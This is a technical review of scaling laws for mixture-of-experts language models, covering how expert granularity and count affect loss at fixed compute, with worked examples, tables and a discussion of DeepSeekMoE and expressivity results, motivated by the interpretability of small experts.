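# Granularity scaling laws and the capability cost of fine-grained expert layers

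## Expert layers, granularity and how to measure a capability cost

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer is a part of a neural language model that contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one piece of text. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call the design the dominant choice for scaling large language models. It is attractive because the model can store far more parameters (weights, the numbers adjusted during training) than it has to compute with at each step. Designers have to decide how large each expert should be. They can split the same number of weights into eight big experts or thousands of tiny ones, and a layer's granularity is how finely its weights are split.

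To get the lowest prediction error for their money, model builders use scaling laws, which are fitted equations that predict the error from a model's size, the amount of training data and the shape of its layers. The laws differ on the best granularity. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) found that the best expert size shrinks as budgets grow. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen et al., 2025) and *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2025) found that an intermediate granularity works best and that it changes little with scale.

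Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, want small experts because an expert that is tiny and rarely active may represent one recognisable thing. If the size they want is far smaller than the size that predicts text best, models that are easier to interpret will be weaker. How much weaker depends partly on what we hold equal when comparing them.

### From one feed-forward network to many

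A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries each token through the model as a list of numbers, a vector, whose length is the model width. Each block of the model does two things to this vector. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward layer works on each token by itself. The feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer hidden vector, applies a simple nonlinear function φ to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the model width:

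FFN(x) = φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The entries of the hidden vector are the layer's neurons. By convention, their number is four times the model width. A model of width 2,048 therefore has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer and, ignoring the small terms b₁ and b₂, 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 or about 33.6 million weights. Feed-forward layers hold most of a transformer's parameters and take most of its computation, as Krajewski and colleagues point out, so they are the natural place to economise. Many recent models use a gated variant, which applies two matrices to the input separately, multiplies the results entry by entry, and uses a third matrix to return to the model width.

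An MoE layer replaces this one network with a set of experts. Suppose there are 128 of them, each an ordinary feed-forward network with only 512 hidden neurons. A token passes through the layer as follows.

1. The router, a small learned matrix with one row per expert, multiplies each row with the token's vector and gets one score per expert.
2. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
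3. It turns the k scores into positive weights that add up to one. If k is 2 and the top scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the usual formula (a softmax over the two) gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
4. The k experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

Some designs add a shared expert, which processes every token without routing. The router has to score every expert for each token, so it uses little compute when there are few experts but more as their number grows. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) starts from this problem.

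Left alone, training tends to spoil the arrangement. An expert that happens to do well early receives more tokens, improves faster and then receives more still, and in the bad case the router ends up ignoring other experts altogether. The standard remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. In the form that Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, use, the penalty is

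α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here N is the number of experts, f the fraction of inputs that go to a given expert, P the average probability that the router assigns to that expert, and α a small constant (0.01 in their experiments). With 128 experts in perfect balance, every f and every P is 1/128 and the penalty is 0.01. If the router sent every input to a single expert with probability 1, the penalty would be 1.28.

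Other methods change the selection itself. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) relies mainly on a bias that the layer adds to each expert's score before it picks the top k. The bias rises whenever an expert has been getting too few tokens. It affects only which experts are chosen, and the weights in the sum still come from the original scores. Krajewski and colleagues instead let each expert pick its tokens, which guarantees balance. In principle, all these rules somewhat hinder interpretability, because an expert devoted to a rare concept would have few tokens and a balancing rule would send it more whether or not they fit.

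### Counting parameters

An MoE model has two parameter counts. Active parameters are the weights the model uses to process one token: attention, the router, any shared experts and the k selected experts. Total parameters are all the weights the model stores.

In the layer above, each expert holds 2 × 2,048 × 512, or about 2.1 million, weights, and the 128 experts together hold 268 million. That is eight times as many as in the dense layer, where every token uses every weight, so the expansion rate, E, is 8. If 16 experts are active for each token, the token passes through 33.6 million expert weights, the same number as in the dense layer. The activation ratio, which is the share of experts active for one token, is then 16/128, or 12.5%.

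The activation ratio counts only experts, so it differs from the active share of all parameters, which includes the attention weights used for every token. Ling-mini-beta, a pilot model that Tian and colleagues trained at Ant Group, routes each token to 12 of 384 experts and also uses one shared expert. Its activation ratio is 13/385, or 3.4%, but 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters are active, or 4.9%. Papers may use "sparsity" to mean one minus either figure. Sarkar and colleagues use it to mean one minus the active share of all parameters.

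### Three meanings of granularity

Krajewski and colleagues introduced granularity as a scaling-law variable and defined it as the hidden width of the dense layer divided by the hidden width of one expert. Since they set the dense width at four times the model width,

G = 4 × model width / expert width

At G = 1, every expert is as large as the layer it replaces. At G = 2, each of those experts is split in half and each token goes to twice as many experts, so the number of active parameters stays the same. In general, the layer has G × E experts, or 16 × 8 = 128 in the running example.

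Tian and colleagues, of the Ling team at Ant Group, instead define granularity as 2 × model width / expert width. This gives half the value for the same expert, which they name as one reason their findings look different from earlier ones. With a model width of 2,048 and an expert width of 512, the first definition gives 16 and theirs gives 8. Their recommended range of 8 to 12 is therefore 16 to 24 under the first definition. From here on, G follows the first definition, and values reported in the Ling convention are doubled to match.

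At Tencent, Zhao and colleagues define G as the number of experts active for one token, shared ones included. This has no fixed relation to the other two. The example layer could send each token to 16 experts of width 512, or to 8, or to 4, and the widths alone do not settle which. In the arrangement of Krajewski and colleagues the two numbers do coincide, because they always activate as much hidden width as the dense layer had, but most later models do not keep to that rule. To convert a Tencent value one needs the model width and the expert width as well. Where a paper gives the active parameter count instead of the expert width, one can recover the width from their approximation

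active parameters ≈ (4 × head width × number of heads + 3 × G × expert width) × model width × number of layers

but only if one also knows the number of layers and the dimensions of the attention heads. The 3 is there because their experts are gated and have three matrices.

Because of that factor of three, a gated expert of width 512 has 50% more weights than an ungated one with the same width and G, so experts with equal granularity can differ in size. Ling-mini-beta's granularity also depends heavily on the definition used. Its model width is 2,048 and its expert width is 384, which makes G about 21 by the first definition and about 11 by the second, while the Tencent count is 13. The paper gives 12, which matches the number of routed experts per token but not the paper's own formula.

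Sarkar and colleagues use the term "expert split factor" instead of "granularity". They define it as the width of the dense reference layer divided by the expert width. It equals G when the reference layer is four times as wide as the model.

### The loss law

Loss is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. For each token one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Lower is better. Most scaling laws for MoE models extend one equation for dense models, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which carries the name of their model, Chinchilla:

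L = c + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term c is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is not fully predictable. The term a/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and b/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

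Krajewski and colleagues fitted these dense-model constants to their own runs: c = 0.47, a = 16.3, α = 0.126, b = 26.7 and β = 0.127. For a dense model with 85 million parameters and 33 billion training tokens, the three terms are 0.47, 1.63 and 1.23, which give a loss of about 3.3. Doubling the parameters lowers the second term by 0.14, and doubling the data lowers the third by 0.10. Each further doubling removes the same percentage of a smaller term, so a modest difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute.

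Parameters and tokens also determine training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training. Each token takes roughly six operations per active parameter, two to run the model forward and four to compute how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

A scaling law for an MoE model has to specify whether N means active or total parameters, and its constants can shift with the number and size of the experts. MoE scaling laws differ mainly in how they include these extra quantities. Krajewski and colleagues, for instance, let granularity change only the model-size term.

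### Why interpretability researchers want tiny experts

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one human-recognisable concept. Most neurons in dense models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one. A single neuron might respond to both closing brackets and the names of rivers, so an observer can learn little from its activity alone.

The leading explanation is superposition. On this account, a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its hidden vectors. A hidden vector with 500 entries has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store many more features if their directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, where one feature weakly activates others. As long as any given text contains only a few of the features, the interference does little harm and the extra capacity is worth having.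 However, superposition makes individual neurons harder to interpret, because each one takes part in many features.

Researchers can train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate a model's features after training, but this takes a lot of data and compute for every layer. A model whose features were already separate at the end of training would not need this step, and there are reasons to expect better separation in an MoE model than in a dense one. The router sends each expert only a restricted family of tokens, and features in different experts cannot interfere inside a shared hidden vector. Each family can be narrower when there are more experts and fewer of them are active. An observer may then be able to label whole experts instead of neurons, as Herbst and colleagues propose, or remove an ability by switching off an expert, which is part of the motive for Monet, a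 design with a very large number of experts.

Some small-scale evidence supports the idea. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that experts in image classifiers became steadily less polysemantic as their number rose from 32 to 1,024, although the measure was an imperfect one, namely how far removing an expert damaged a single image class and left the others alone. Chaudhari and colleagues built toy networks that had to squeeze 100 artificial features through 20 hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. One network was dense. The others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and the packing loosened as the number of experts went up. (They use "monosemantic" loosely, for less superposition. Features can be free of interference and still spread over several neurons.)

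The dense toy network also had lower reconstruction error than the MoE networks, by about 0.03 to 0.08, which Chaudhari and colleagues attribute to its superposition. The gap closed as the number of experts increased. The networks had equal total parameters, but the dense one used all 20 dimensions on every input while the MoE networks used 4 or 5, so it did four or five times as much computation per input. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the MoE networks' higher error was a capability cost of having less superposition or a result of doing less computation.

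### What "capability cost" can mean

The capability cost of an interpretable design is how much worse its loss or benchmark score is than that of the best alternative at equal cost. "Equal cost" can mean at least four things, and which one is relevant depends on who is asking.

Matching models on training compute suits a laboratory with a fixed budget for a training run. Matching them on active parameters roughly equalizes the compute needed to run the finished models per token. If both models train on the same number of tokens, it also nearly equalizes training compute, but not exactly, because some of the work in attention grows with the length of the text rather than the number of weights. Matching on total parameters is useful when memory is limited, and it helps show whether a model's layout or its capacity explains a result. For the second reason, Herbst and colleagues, who otherwise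 match models on active parameters, add a comparison between OLMoE, with about 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters, and a related dense model with 7 billion. Wall-clock time and memory on real hardware are what a company pays for, but a comparison that matches models on them is the hardest to reproduce elsewhere.

In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) list three models that need almost identical compute per token but range from 5.28 to 10.02 billion total parameters. They argue that a fair comparison has to state compute per token, active parameters and total parameters together.

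Ling-mini-beta did better than a dense model on some measures and worse on others. Tian and colleagues trained both models on the same trillion tokens. The final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the average benchmark scores were 45.5 for Ling-mini-beta and 44.0 for the dense model.

| Cost of reaching similar quality | Ling-mini-beta | Dense model | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (6 × active parameters × tokens) | about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs | about 37 × 10²¹ FLOPs | Ling-mini-beta |
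| Active parameters | 0.85 billion | 6.11 billion | Ling-mini-beta |
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.11 billion | Dense model |

The MoE model needs about a seventh of the dense model's computation but about three times its storage, so it is the better choice when computation is the main expense, and the dense model is better when memory for the weights is limited. Tian and colleagues count only theoretical operations and acknowledge that actual running time can differ.

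Models can rank differently when they are compared by running time or hardware use instead of by operation count. In one of Krajewski and colleagues' small models, G = 8 reached the best loss for a given wall-clock time, and G = 16 did worse because the extra routing cancelled the gain from finer experts. Sarkar and colleagues found that the order of their training runs reversed when they measured the hardware capacity a model occupied instead of the operations it requires in theory. This matters for interpretable designs because they use many tiny experts, and operation counts are likely to understate the hardware use of such designs.

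### Efficiency leverage

A gap of 0.03 in loss is hard to judge. It may be trivial or expensive depending on the data and on how far training has already gone, and losses from different datasets are not comparable at all. Tian and colleagues therefore restate such gaps as a ratio of compute, which they call efficiency leverage:

EL = compute the dense model needs to reach a given loss / compute the MoE model needs to reach the same loss

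A leverage of 2 means the MoE model reaches the same loss with half the compute, and a value below 1 means the dense model is more efficient. Estimating leverage involves training several models of each kind, fitting a curve of loss against compute to each family, and measuring the horizontal distance between the curves. Because the curves are shallow, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. For example, if loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, a model that is 1% worse in loss needs about 22% more compute to catch up. When both models train on the same number of tokens, leverage reduces to the ratio of their compute per token. Tian and colleagues' claim of "over 7" for Ling-mini-beta is based on this shortcut and a single pair of models.

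The dense model in the numerator is a common reference point, but measuring a capability cost usually requires a comparison with the best alternative model. Suppose that at some target loss a well-tuned MoE model has a leverage of 7 and an interpretable one has 3.5. The interpretable model needs much less compute than the dense baseline, so its designers could truthfully report that they gave up nothing relative to that baseline. It still needs twice the compute of the well-tuned MoE model. Dividing the first leverage by the second gives this factor, provided that both refer to the same loss. Leverage measures only compute, so a design with high leverage can still need more memory or time than an alternative.

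## How the number of experts affects loss at fixed compute

Adding experts to a layer without changing their size or the number that each token uses gives the model more total parameters but barely changes the computation per token. Splitting experts into smaller ones also raises the expert count, but it is a different change, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the two separately. Interpretable designs usually make both changes at once, so if a many-expert model beats a baseline, the gain may come from the extra parameters rather than the smaller experts.

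### The first law and its predicted crossover

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, reported the first large study of expert count. At DeepMind they trained 168 models, starting from dense transformers of six sizes and replacing every second feed-forward layer with 2 to 512 experts. Each expert was as large as the layer it replaced, and each token went to one of them. All the models, whatever their size, trained on 130 billion tokens. The results fitted this law:

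log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

N is the number of parameters that each token uses. Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit of adding experts levels off when there are very many. For the best of three routing methods, a = −0.082, b = −0.108 and c = 0.009, and Ê cannot rise above about 314.

The c term makes the benefit of experts depend on model size. At a fixed model size N, the log of the loss changes with log Ê at a rate of b + c log N. At 100 million parameters this rate is −0.108 + 0.009 × 8 = −0.036, and going from a dense model to 64 experts lowers the loss by about 11%. At 10 billion parameters the rate is −0.018, and the same step lowers the loss by about 6%. The rate reaches zero near a trillion parameters, beyond which a dense model should do better than an MoE model. Clark and colleagues put this crossover at 937 billion parameters for their best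 router and at 85 and 83 billion for the other two.

These crossover estimates are uncertain. The largest model in the study had 200 billion total parameters, so a crossover at 937 billion active parameters is a long extrapolation. The crossover is also 10^(−b/c), so small errors in the coefficients change it greatly. Raising c from 0.009 to 0.010 would lower it from a trillion parameters to about 63 billion. Clark and colleagues warned that it also depends heavily on the number of training tokens and should rise with more of them.

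### Why a fixed dataset misleads

Later work rejected the prediction because it was based on training with those 130 billion tokens. A model with 937 billion active parameters would get about one token for every seven parameters, which is very little training for any architecture. The shortage is worse for an MoE model, because each expert is trained only on the tokens the router sends it. With 64 evenly used experts and one active per token, each expert is trained on about 2 billion tokens.

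Tian and colleagues searched for the best split of a compute budget between model size and training data, both for dense models and for MoE models with 4 of 64 experts active plus a shared one. By their fitted formulas, at 10²⁰ FLOPs the best dense model trains on about 22 billion tokens and the best MoE model on about 34 billion, with a third less computation per token. At 10²² FLOPs, the predictions are about 180 billion and 320 billion tokens. The researchers conclude that a fixed dataset leaves MoE models undertrained relative to dense ones. Their full-scale comparison was consistent with this, since the dense model learned faster early on and Ling-mini-beta caught up later.

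Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, added the number of tokens, D, to the equation:

L = aÊ^δ N^(α + γ ln Ê) + bÊ^ω D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

They fitted it to more than 280 runs with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, again with full-size experts and one active per token. In this law, the number of experts affects how fast loss falls with model size and, separately, with data. They chose this form because earlier studies had found that the advantage of MoE shrinks as models grow on a fixed dataset but grows when a model of fixed size is trained on more text. Clark and colleagues' observation therefore still holds for a fixed dataset. But when model size and data grow together, as is optimal under the law, the compute saved by using an MoE model increases with scale.

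The new study also tuned the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) separately for each expert count. The best rate fell as the number of experts grew, and with 32 experts it was about 42% of the dense model's. Using the same rate for every model would have put some at a disadvantage.

The fitted law gives these compute-optimal configurations (active parameters / training tokens):

| Training compute | Dense | 8 experts | 32 experts |
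|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 1.7 billion / 9.7 billion | 0.99 billion / 17 billion | 0.67 billion / 24.9 billion |
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 5.7 billion / 29.3 billion | 3.8 billion / 44.3 billion | 2.85 billion / 58.4 billion |
| 10²² FLOPs | 18.8 billion / 88.6 billion | 14.4 billion / 115.8 billion | 12.2 billion / 136.9 billion |

At each compute budget, more experts lowered the predicted loss, provided that the model shrank and the dataset grew as shown. By these figures, 130 billion tokens is the right amount of training data for a 32-expert model with about 12 billion active parameters. Clark and colleagues' main crossover is at a model more than 70 times that size.

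Both groups find that MoE models need more text than dense ones, but they disagree on how the difference changes with scale. Ludziejewski and colleagues find that a 32-expert model needs 2.6 times as many tokens as a dense one at 10²⁰ FLOPs and only 1.5 times as many at 10²². In Tian and colleagues' fits, the ratio rises from about 1.5 to 1.8 over the same range. The two groups' expert layers differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which trend would hold for a much larger run.

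### Sparser models win when total size is free

When compute is fixed but total parameters can vary, the evidence favors sparser models. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) varied total size and sparsity (S, one minus the activation ratio) together at several training budgets. For each budget, they fitted a smooth surface to the losses and found its lowest point. At every budget, the loss fell steadily as S rose. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left compute for training on more tokens.

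Their scaling law extends the Chinchilla equation with two terms:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

Here N is the total number of parameters, and 1 − S is roughly the share of them that is active. The second-to-last term lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size. In 2026, Sarkar and colleagues fitted the same form to their own runs, using their own definition of sparsity, and again found that sparser models reached a lower loss at every compute budget measured in model FLOPs.

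Tian and colleagues on the Ling team isolated the number of experts more cleanly. They fixed the size of the experts, the number active and the computation per token, then raised the total number of experts from 2 to 256, which lowered the activation ratio from 100% to 0.8%. The sparsest model had the lowest loss at every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Its efficiency leverage over a dense model also grew with the budget, the reverse of what the 2022 law would suggest.

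That growth is compatible with Abnar and colleagues' finding that the curve of loss against sparsity had about the same slope at every budget, because closing the same gap in loss takes a larger multiple of compute at a high budget than at a low one. In theory, leverage could instead stay the same at every budget if loss followed a simple power of compute and adding experts changed only the constant. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) considers when adding experts mainly changes the constants of a scaling law rather than its exponents.

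The Ling sweep stops at 256 experts, so it does not show a point where adding experts stops helping. Other results suggest that returns diminish near that number. The 2022 law levels off at a similar count, and Tian and colleagues cite earlier work by Zoph and colleagues in which the gains shrank considerably beyond 256 experts.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 goes somewhat further in expert count, though not in activation ratio. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with a trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 384 routed experts, of which each token uses 8. For the report's "sparsity scaling law", the developers kept 8 routed experts and one shared expert active and varied the total, according to the figure caption that Guo (2025) reproduces. Sparsity in this law means total experts divided by active ones, so K2's value is 384/8 = 48. According to an online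 summary, *kimi K2*, a model with sparsity 48 needs 1.69 times less compute than one with sparsity 8, which corresponds to 64 experts, to reach the same loss. Six times as many experts therefore cut training compute by about 40%, a large reduction that is worthwhile only for a laboratory with enough memory for the extra experts.

### What a memory limit changes

Suppose instead that total parameters are fixed along with compute. Making the model sparser then reduces its active parameters, which leaves compute for more training tokens. Halving the active share allows about twice as many tokens. Whether loss falls depends on whether tokens or active parameters were limiting it more.

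Abnar and colleagues found a best sparsity in this setting, with higher loss on either side. The best sparsity rose with total size, because a large model on a small budget gets too few training tokens. Above a certain size, making the model sparser always lowered loss. With total size held constant, a larger compute budget lowered the best sparsity.

Ludziejewski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by asking which expert count is best on particular hardware. They assumed two bytes per parameter and reserved memory to store a context of 16,000 tokens. A consumer graphics card has 24 GB of memory, a single H100 has 80 GB, and a node of eight H100s has 640 GB.

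| Training compute | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 16 experts | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² FLOPs | 4 experts | 16 experts | 32 or more |
| 10²³ FLOPs | dense | 8 experts | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ FLOPs | dense | dense | 16 experts |

Dense models reach lower loss than mixture-of-experts models when the compute budget is large and memory is limited. With that much compute, even a dense model can train on abundant text, so adding tokens reduces loss only a little and adding active parameters reduces it more.

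The table also shows that MoE can be the better choice when memory is scarce, contrary to its reputation. To test this, Ludziejewski and colleagues trained a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters and MoE models with 2 and 4 experts, all with the same total parameters and training compute. The MoE models reached a lower loss, even when the dense model had trained well past its compute-optimal number of tokens, and they needed 36% and 61% less computation per token. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest that an MoE model with up to 8 experts will reach a lower loss than a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on the dense model's number of tokens multiplied by its number of experts. For example, a 4-expert model with 1.1 billion total parameters trained on 32 billion tokens would reach a lower loss than a compute-optimal dense model of the same size trained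 on 8 billion. The rule assumes that enough training text is available, and the researchers limit it to 8 experts because the scaling law is less reliable for heavily overtrained models.

### Tencent's best active share

Zhao and colleagues appear to contradict the findings above, largely because they held different quantities constant. Their law predicts that the best share of parameters to activate is 43% for a model with about 20 billion total parameters and 20% for one with a trillion, far more than the 3% that Kimi K2 activates.

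| Study | Held fixed | Free to change | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Training tokens | Total parameters, compute | More experts, up to a crossover size |
| Abnar and colleagues | Training compute | Total parameters, tokens | As sparse as possible |
| Abnar and colleagues, second analysis | Training compute, total parameters | Tokens | Intermediate, unless the model is large for its budget |
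| Tian and colleagues | Training compute, compute per token | Total parameters | Sparsest tested (0.8% of experts) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Total parameters, tokens | Training compute | 20–43% of parameters active |

In the Tencent experiments, a model with more active parameters did more computation on the same text, so it is unsurprising that very sparse models did not win. But loss also rose again when the active share became very large. To raise the share without changing total parameters or the number of active experts, Zhao and colleagues made each expert wider and cut the number of routed experts. For example, doubling the width in a layer with 32 routed experts and one shared expert leaves room for only 15 or 16 routed ones. They attribute the rising loss to having fewer experts to choose from, and note that loss generally falls if more experts are activated instead of each being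 made wider. Their optimal active share therefore also reflects expert size, and their law has a separate term for the number of active experts.

For a trillion-parameter model with their recommended expert settings, the part of the fitted law that depends on active parameters, N_a, is approximately

31.1/N_a^0.238 + 0.073 × N_a/N

As active parameters increase, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when about 20% of parameters are active, but going from 5% to 20% lowers the loss by only about 0.014 and quadruples the compute.

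The same law gives a different best active share when compute is fixed. An appendix to the paper derives this version by reducing the number of tokens as active parameters increase. For a model with a trillion parameters and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of training compute, roughly that of Kimi K2, the published constants give a best active share near 8%. With a tenth of the compute, it is just under 3%. These figures are large extrapolations, since Zhao and colleagues fitted the law to models of at most 3.4 billion parameters and checked it on models of up to 9 billion. They still show that much of the apparent conflict disappears when compute is fixed.

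Zhao and colleagues account for resource use differently. They raise the active share one percentage point at a time and stop when the next step would reduce the loss by less than a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.005 gives their practical recommendation of 5% to 9%. A threshold of 0.001 gives 11% to 22% for the same models, so the recommendation depends as much on the smallest improvement in loss they consider worthwhile as on the scaling law. The burden of extra total parameters also depends on hardware, and Sarkar and colleagues find that hardware limits determine the best sparsity in practice.

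## Splitting experts and sharing some of them: DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE

Splitting experts, unlike adding them, changes neither the total nor the active parameters of a layer. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built language models on this idea. Later that year, *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) tested the parts of the idea one at a time for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Newer models have long since overtaken the models in both papers, but the papers are still useful because they include comparisons at equal total and active parameters, which separate the effect of expert size from that of having more parameters.

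### Two changes to the expert layer

DeepSeekMoE started from GShard, an earlier design in which each expert is as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer and every token goes to two experts. Dai and colleagues saw two weaknesses in designs like this. When a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each one receives tokens on many unrelated subjects and must store all that knowledge in the same weights. Different experts also often require the same common knowledge to process their tokens, so several of them learn it separately, which wastes capacity.

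One gets from a GShard layer to theirs in five steps. The numbers in parentheses are for their smallest model.

1. Begin with N full-sized experts, of which each token uses K (16 and 2).
2. Divide the hidden width of each expert by m and have m times as many experts (with m = 4, that makes 64 experts of a quarter the width).
3. Send each token to mK experts instead of K (8 instead of 2). The token still passes through the same number of expert weights.
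4. Make K_s of the small experts shared, so that every token uses them (1).
5. Let the router choose the other mK − K_s from the mN − K_s that remain (7 of 63).

The small experts start from random weights, so nobody cuts up a trained network. If a full-sized expert is four times as wide as the model, m equals G, and the layer in this example has G = 4. For a token vector u, the layer computes

output = u + (sum of the shared experts' outputs) + (g₁ × FFN₁(u) + g₂ × FFN₂(u) + …)

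where the last sum runs over the experts that the router selected. The shared experts have no router weight. The weights g come from a softmax over all the routed experts, and the layer does not rescale them after the selection, so they add up to less than one.

Dai and colleagues expected small experts to specialize in narrower subjects. They also expected the shared expert to store common knowledge, so that the other experts would not each need their own copy.

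### Counting combinations

DeepSeekMoE argues for splitting experts because it increases the number of combinations available to each token. With 16 experts and 2 active, a token can go to any of 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts with 8 active, and a token can then go to any of 4,426,165,368 sets of eight. The layer has the same number of weights and does the same amount of computation, but it can choose a far more specific combination of experts for each token.

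That is a reason to expect some benefit, but not proof of one. The 4.4 billion combinations all draw on the same 64 experts, so they are not trained separately. Each expert belongs to one in eight combinations, so training that improves one combination also changes hundreds of millions of others. We also can't tell from the count whether the router learns to pick useful combinations, or whether text contains enough structure for them to matter.

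The number of combinations is also a poor guide to the rest of DeepSeek's design. Making one of the 64 experts shared leaves 7 to choose from the other 63, which cuts the number of combinations by seven eighths, to about 553 million. Fixing one of the two active experts in a full-sized GShard layer causes the same proportional loss, from 120 combinations to 15. Dai and colleagues trained such a model, and it did better than plain GShard on most of their benchmarks.

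### What the expressivity theorem proves

Boix-Adsera and Rigollet (2025), in *The power of fine-grained experts*, put the counting argument on firmer ground. They studied expressivity, which is the range of functions a network can compute if one is free to choose its weights. (They use "granularity" for the number of active experts, k. When the active parameters stay the same, more active experts means smaller ones.)

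They compared a layer that activates k of m experts with one that activates k′ of m′ experts. Both have the same number of active parameters. Write C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k experts from m. If m is at least some constant times k, and

C(m′, k′) < c × C(m, k)^0.99

then the finer layer can compute some function f that the other layer cannot approximate with any choice of weights. The mean squared error is always more than c times the mean squared size of f. Here c is a small positive constant, and the proof does not determine its value. The coarser layer may even have more total parameters, as long as its number of combinations stays below the limit.

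The reason is easiest to see in an artificial case where every expert ignores its input and outputs a fixed vector. The layer's output then depends only on which experts the router picks, so it can take at most C(m, k) different values. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet show that some routing vectors divide the possible inputs fairly evenly among the combinations, with at least a ninth of the combinations each getting at least half of an equal share. They choose the experts' output vectors so that two selections with few experts in common give clearly different sums. A layer with far fewer combinations must give the same output in many regions where f takes different values, and it makes an error in most of them.

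They extended the proof to linear experts and then to experts with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is the most realistic of the three cases. The ReLU version needs further assumptions:

- The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or are uniform over a ball.
- Each expert has at least a constant times log m neurons.
- Both layers have the same number of active neurons.
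- That number is at most 0.99 times the model width.

Language models generally don't meet the last condition. Ling-mini-beta, for example, has a model width of 2,048 but 4,992 neurons across its 13 active experts. The case where a layer has twice as many active neurons as the model width is an open problem, according to Boix-Adsera and Rigollet. Their layers also weight the selected experts equally, whereas the DeepSeek layer weights them by router score.

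To illustrate the theorem, they describe a model that has to answer questions on mathematics, biology and business in English, French and Korean. If only one expert is active at a time, the layer needs nine experts, one for each pair of topic and language. If two are active, it needs six, three for the topics and three for the languages. The difference grows with the number of topics and languages, so ten of each would take 100 experts in the first case and 20 in the second. But using fewer experts this way requires that knowledge of the topic can be separated from knowledge of the language. If answering biology questions in French required knowledge that was of no use for biology in English or for business in French, that pair would need its own expert in either design.

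Boix-Adsera and Rigollet also tested whether the effect appears in training. They generated teacher layers with random weights and trained student layers with slightly more active parameters to imitate them on Gaussian inputs of dimension 256. A student learned the task only if it had at least about as many active experts as the teacher. When the teacher used 8 of 16 experts, students with fewer than 8 active experts failed even with up to 16 times as many total parameters.

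A random teacher, however, uses its many combinations of experts, and modeling text may not require so many. The paper applies its formula to DeepSeek-V3, which routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, giving about 4 × 10¹⁴ combinations. It suggests that a layer with one active expert would need on the order of 10¹⁴ experts to imitate it. This estimate is a heuristic because the formula's constant is unknown, and it concerns the hardest function such a layer could compute. The theorem does not cover how easily training finds good weights, so it cannot predict how much splitting experts will lower a language model's loss.

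### DeepSeekMoE at three sizes

That requires training models, which Dai and colleagues did at about 2, 16 and 145 billion total parameters, measuring loss on the Pile, a public collection of text. The percentages below compare computation per token. Both models in each row trained on the same number of tokens, so the percentages also apply to training compute.

| DeepSeekMoE model | Tokens | Baseline | Compute relative to baseline | Loss: DeepSeekMoE / baseline |
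|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 billion | 100 billion | GShard, same size | 100% | 1.808 / 1.867 |
| 2.0 billion | 100 billion | GShard, experts 1.5 times as large | 74% | 1.808 / 1.808 |
| 2.0 billion | 100 billion | All 16 full-sized experts always active | 17% | 1.808 / 1.806 |
| 16.4 billion | 2 trillion | DeepSeek 7B, dense | 41% | 0.74 / 0.75 (bits per byte) |
| 144.6 billion | 245 billion | GShard, 136.5 billion | 102% | 1.876 / 1.961 |
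| 144.6 billion | 245 billion | DeepSeek 67B, dense | 28.5% | 1.876 / 1.905 |
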